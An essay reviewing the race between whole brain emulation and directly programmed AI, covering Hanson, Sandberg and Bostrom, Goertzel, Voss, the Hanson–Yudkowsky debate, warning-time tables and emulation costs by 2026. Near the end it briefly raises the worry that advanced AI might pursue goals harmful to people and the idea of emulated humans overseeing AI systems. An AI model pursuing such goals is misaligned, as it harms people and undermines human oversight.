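Hanson compared the two routes to two ways of getting a program onto a new kind of computer. A programmer can rewrite the program from scratch, which requires knowing what it does, or port the old version, which requires knowing only the language it uses. He likened AI research to rewriting and uploading to porting, with the behaviour of cells and synapses as the language. Hanson thought a good enough model of each small unit of the brain must exist, because ordinary physics and chemistry act locally and brain states survive small disturbances, but he accepted that the model might be hard to find.

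He did not assume that programmers would stop improving. People in 1994 could make much better use of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners had. He also expected machines to beat people at many specific tasks. His forecast required only that general machine intelligence arrive late. The profits he foresaw depended on the same delay, since investors would pay to create uploads because, without AI, nothing else could do the work uploads would do.

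Sandberg and Bostrom could set milestones for emulation because it had a defined goal, whereas AI had no such measure of progress. They divided the work into two phases. In the first, laboratories would find out how much detail a model needs and whether a scan can reveal how a cell behaves, and would build an automated pipeline that turns a piece of tissue into a running model. In the second, they would apply the pipeline to a worm, then to an insect or snail that can learn, then to a mouse, a larger mammal and a human. Work on each technology could start before the others were finished, though slow progress in one could reduce demand for the rest.

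Milestones are a good way to track an emulation project, but they are little help in predicting whether emulation or directly programmed AI would come first. They give the order of the stages but not the time between them, and nobody could say whether going from an insect emulation to a mouse emulation would take five years or fifty. The lack of a similar measure of progress for AI did not mean that AI was far away.

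### Goertzel and Voss

Ben Goertzel gave dates for both routes in a talk published in early 2007. Goertzel (2007) thought the brain route was safer, since anyone who mapped what the brain does and reproduced it in a computer was bound to get an intelligent machine. If the brain turned out to use quantum effects, engineers could build a quantum computer. But they would have to wait for neuroscientists, who did not yet understand higher-level thought at all, and he guessed that the wait would last until around 2040. With a concerted effort and enough funding, computer scientists might build an intelligent machine of their own design by 2020, and his own project might do so in five years if everything went right. He admitted that this route was riskier, because researchers might not be clever enough to find a working design.

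He used "the brain route" to mean learning how the brain works and reproducing those processes, not necessarily copying a brain in detail. His complaint about higher-level thought therefore applies to reverse engineering but not to copying. Waiting for a map of the brain would delay both approaches.

Goertzel's own system, Novamente, controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world built on a free video game engine. A human teacher controlled a second figure and could talk to the system through a chat window. The early lessons were games of fetch and tests of whether the system remembered that a hidden object still existed. Goertzel planned to raise an artificial baby that would learn everything from experience. At the time of the talk, the software was about 40 per cent complete, and three people were working on it full-time.

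Later that year, Goertzel's journal article *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* described the alternatives. According to a summary by Proulx (2007), Goertzel considered Kurzweil's scenario one of several plausible futures, along with slow, steady progress and a dead end. In Kurzweil's scenario, researchers scan brains, emulate them and study the emulations to design better machines. Goertzel thought Kurzweil was too confident and should have given confidence intervals with his dates. His own proposal was to put talking parrots into Second Life, an online virtual world, where they could learn language from thousands of users. He thought systems taught this way could appear before a full emulation of a human brain.

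Peter Voss, who was also trying to build a general AI, rejected Kurzweil's plan to reverse engineer the brain. He thought it was a very hard way to solve the problem, with tools badly suited to the job, and might take many decades. He preferred to work out what an intelligent system has to do and then find the best way to do it with available technology.

Voss had a good point about tools, since an engineer who only wants the result can skip most of the arithmetic needed to imitate a synapse, as Moravec did in his estimate of the brain's computing power. But Voss's method assumes that engineers can specify what intelligence has to do, which Hanson doubted. Neither Voss nor Goertzel was a neutral judge, because both were developing rival systems.

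### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, debated its future with Hanson in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. On 18 November Hanson said they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that it could come either from emulation or from direct coding, which would take a few big insights and many small ones. He said they disagreed "modestly" about which was more likely to succeed first.

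Hanson agreed with most older AI researchers that their goal was many decades away. Trend projections suggested that emulation would take two to six decades, arriving between 2028 and 2068, so he guessed that it would come first. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky thought direct coding had the better chance. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded program might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

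Hanson's comparison relied on the opinions of people in the field for AI and on trends for emulation. Trends are most useful for things that improve steadily, such as computing power, but no trend showed when biologists would learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its image.

The disagreement came from different views of what makes a mind powerful. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. He thought a small group with the right insights could build a system that learned the rest. Hanson gave more weight to content, the huge number of separate innovations that evolution and culture have accumulated. He had objected the day before that even if evolution designed the brain badly, this would not show how much of a mind's ability comes from architecture and how much from content. If most of it comes from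 content, people would take a very long time to write a mind by hand and could get the content all at once by copying a brain, but they would not need the copy if most of it comes from architecture.

Yudkowsky also distrusted attempts to create intelligence without understanding it. In a post of 7 December, he called this a common failure mode, according to a summary by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*.

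On 22 November Hanson had described how a race among emulation companies might go. An attempt costing a trillion dollars with a 1 per cent chance of success might be worthwhile for society, but he doubted that anyone could persuade investors to pay for it. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try and most to fail within a decade. The first working emulation would cost more to run than a human worker earns. Its makers would then look for shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane, and he thought they would easily cut the cost by several orders of magnitude.

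Yudkowsky objected to the shortcuts. He could accept somebody emulating a whole bird, but he thought it was a much stronger claim that they could make the emulation several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing how it worked. He argued that a technology that could do that to a human mind without driving it insane could also be used to improve the mind. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. This answers part of the objection, because engineers can find unnecessary detail by trial and error, removing pieces until the behaviour changes. Once only necessary detail is left, making the emulation more efficient would require knowing what the circuits compute, and Yudkowsky's objection would apply in full.

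Carl Shulman, commenting on the same post, doubted that emulation would stay ahead for long even if it came first. He imagined a researcher who studies for a hundred years in eight hours and then splits into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a living brain. In a month those copies would do about 83 million years of work, and they could experiment on emulated brains to learn how minds work. Shulman thought they could surely build a superhuman AI. Hanson had left other kinds of machine intelligence out of his scenario and said they would need separate posts. Shulman's argument also depends on emulations being fast and cheap, and the first ones might not be.

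### Which part of emulation would arrive last

How much warning people would get before the first human emulation depends on whether scanning, interpretation or simulation matures last. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it unlikely that all three would mature at the same time.

Suppose computing power is last. Laboratories can already scan and interpret any brain, and every year they can afford to run a slightly larger one. Small animals come first. If the work grows in proportion to the number of synapses, the time between an animal emulation and a human one is

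years of warning = T × log10(1/s)

where s is the animal's number of synapses as a share of the human number, and T is the time computers take to become ten times as powerful for the same money. Sandberg and Bostrom used 3.7 years for T on the supercomputer trend and 6.4 on the commodity trend.

| Animal | Synapses, as a share of the human number | Years before a human, supercomputer trend | Years before a human, commodity trend |
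|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 14% | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Cat | 3% | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 9.6 | 16 |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 11 | 19 |

Slower progress in computing would give more warning before human emulation. If memory bandwidth is the limit and takes ten years to improve tenfold, a mouse emulation would come thirty years before a human one.

Money can just as easily shorten the warning between a mouse emulation and a human one, because a thousandfold increase in the budget would provide the extra capacity without any wait for better machines. A working mouse emulation might well attract that kind of investment. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that, if computing power or scanning speed were the limit, the pace would depend on how much people chose to spend. Governments and large investors would then have more control over when human emulation arrived.

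The order changes if the last problem to be solved is scanning resolution, interpreting the scans or modeling neurons. Computers able to run a large brain would already exist by then, so even a small project might go quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating people. Sandberg and Bostrom called this a surprise scenario, in which society would have little time to consider the possibility of human emulation. They did not expect it, and in 2008 thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and the money for large scanning facilities.

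Evidence since then makes interpretation and the neuron models look more likely to be the last to be ready. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues described brain models as severely short of data, and said that wiring diagrams were growing faster than laboratories' ability to record activity across them. The computing power to emulate a mouse brain costs only a few million dollars, but the rules its synapses follow are still not fully known.

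A surprise is therefore more plausible for small animals than it seemed in 2008. If somebody worked out how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, modellers could try the method on a fly very soon. A human brain would still have to be scanned, and by a rough estimate, doing that in a year with improved expansion microscopy would take about 16,000 microscopes and more than a thousand technicians. A project of that size would be hard to assemble quickly or to hide.

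### How the race has gone

Directly programmed AI is far ahead. By late 2026, systems built on language models could often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. They still cannot do some human jobs, but nobody has an accepted emulation of any animal, so it is hard to see how a human emulation could now arrive first.

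Goertzel's guess of 2020 was only a few years early, although Novamente did not fulfil it. Language models learned mainly from text rather than from games such as fetch. They resemble his parrots in that they learned language from what an enormous number of people had said.

Yudkowsky was right about the order, if Hanson described his view correctly, but his reasons have held up less well. Researchers needed new ideas about architecture but not a deep understanding of intelligence, and much of what language models can do comes from the content of their training data. Hanson was right that content is important but wrong to expect it to be slow to acquire without a brain to copy.

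Hanson's original scenario also needed a long gap between affordable brain-scale computers and capable AI. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated that the two would arrive at about the same time, which would leave little time for emulation to get ahead. Emulation's main advantage was that it did not need a theory of intelligence, but training an AI did not need one either.

The milestones of 2008 make it possible to check how far emulation has got.

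| Milestone | What it requires | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right level of detail | Knowing what a model can leave out | Unresolved |
| Function from scans | Inferring how cells behave from their images | Transmitter types in flies, but few electrical properties |
| Complete inventory | The wiring and electrical properties of one whole nervous system | Not reached, even for the worm |
| Automated pipeline | Turning tissue into a model with little human work | Not reached |
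| Partial emulation | A copy of one circuit, built from one animal's data | Models of fly taste and vision come closest |
| Worm | A complete emulation of a simple animal | Models can crawl, but researchers accept none as an emulation |
| Insect or snail | An emulation that can learn | Not reached; the best-tested whole-brain fly model cannot learn |
| Mouse, larger mammal, human | Emulations of increasingly complex brains | No complete wiring diagram for any of them |

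Progress has been concentrated in the early stages. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. They judge that neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of young zebrafish and fruit flies. But no experiment has yet recorded more than 95 per cent of the neurons, across 95 per cent of any animal's brain, in enough detail to show every spike, though they think this could plausibly happen for small animals in the next few years.

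Brain emulation is also a much smaller field than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues counted fewer than 500 people worldwide working specifically on it. Its funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Hanson had doubted that investors would put a trillion dollars into an uncertain route to machine intelligence, but they have since put sums approaching that into AI rather than emulation.

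### Whether a late emulation could still matter

Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw some of AI's effects on their project. They wrote that human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation, but that powerful AI could also greatly speed up neuroscience and so help make emulation possible. They thought emulation research might also help AI, if researchers could run the learning rules of the cortex as a general learning system.

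AI has already begun to help by tracing neurons, and it did not have to reach human level first.

By 2023 some people had a new reason to speed up emulation. They worried that advanced AI might pursue goals harmful to people, and hoped that software based directly on human brains would share human values. The Foresight Institute organised its workshop that year around whether a concerted effort could change the order in which emulation and AI arrived, and Sandberg gave a talk titled "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, Or too Little, Too Late?" The workshop's programme listed three conditions for the plan to work: AI must not be about to arrive, extra effort must speed emulation up a great deal, and doing so must not create other dangers. One possible danger was that the neuroscience would make AI more capable without making it safer.

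The first condition looks much harder to meet now than it did in 2023. The next best hope is that advanced AI would finish emulation soon enough for copies of trusted people to help manage the transition. AI could design the experiments and correct errors in the neuron tracing, but it could not eliminate every delay. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks no matter how many machines are used, and neurons grown in a dish for experiments on learning need months to mature. Because the scan destroys the brain, a careful team would also practise on mice before risking a person. All this would probably take at least six months with excellent luck, and more likely well over a year, and the AI that made it possible would be in use throughout that time.

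The first copies would also be expensive. One emulation running at normal speed would need 1 to 3 petabytes of data, and just holding that would take roughly 12,500 to 37,500 Nvidia H100 chips, which store 80 gigabytes each. At $30,000 per chip, the hardware would cost between $375 million and $1.1 billion. If the chips last five years, that is at least $75 million a year for one emulated worker, excluding electricity. The world stock of such chips is forecast to be roughly 40 million at the end of 2026, and one per cent of it would run between 10 and 32 emulations.

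Hanson expected shortcuts to make emulation cheaper, and they might. But running an emulation faster than a living brain would cost more, and its makers would have to compete for chips with AI systems that already earn money. A few dozen copies of well-chosen people could still give useful advice, though they would be a very small workforce for checking what millions of AI systems were doing.

### A lost race and an impossible project

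None of this shows that emulation is infeasible, since a feasible project can still lose to one with more money and an easier task. The success of language models has no bearing on whether there is a convenient level of detail at which to simulate a brain, whether a scan can reveal the strength of a synapse, or whether a computer can calculate what neurons do.

Hanson's guess that emulation would come before directly programmed AI now looks wrong. The claim that an accurate copy of a brain would behave like the original remains untested, and progress in AI cannot settle it. Repeated failure to copy a fly whose wiring, molecules and activity biologists had all measured would count against the claim, while an emulated fly that remembered a smell the living fly had learned would support it.

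Researchers also have reasons to pursue emulation that do not depend on its arriving before directly programmed AI. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned virtual test animals, on which biologists could test treatments more cheaply than on living ones, and backup copies for people who hope to survive death. These uses have so far attracted far less money than AI has.
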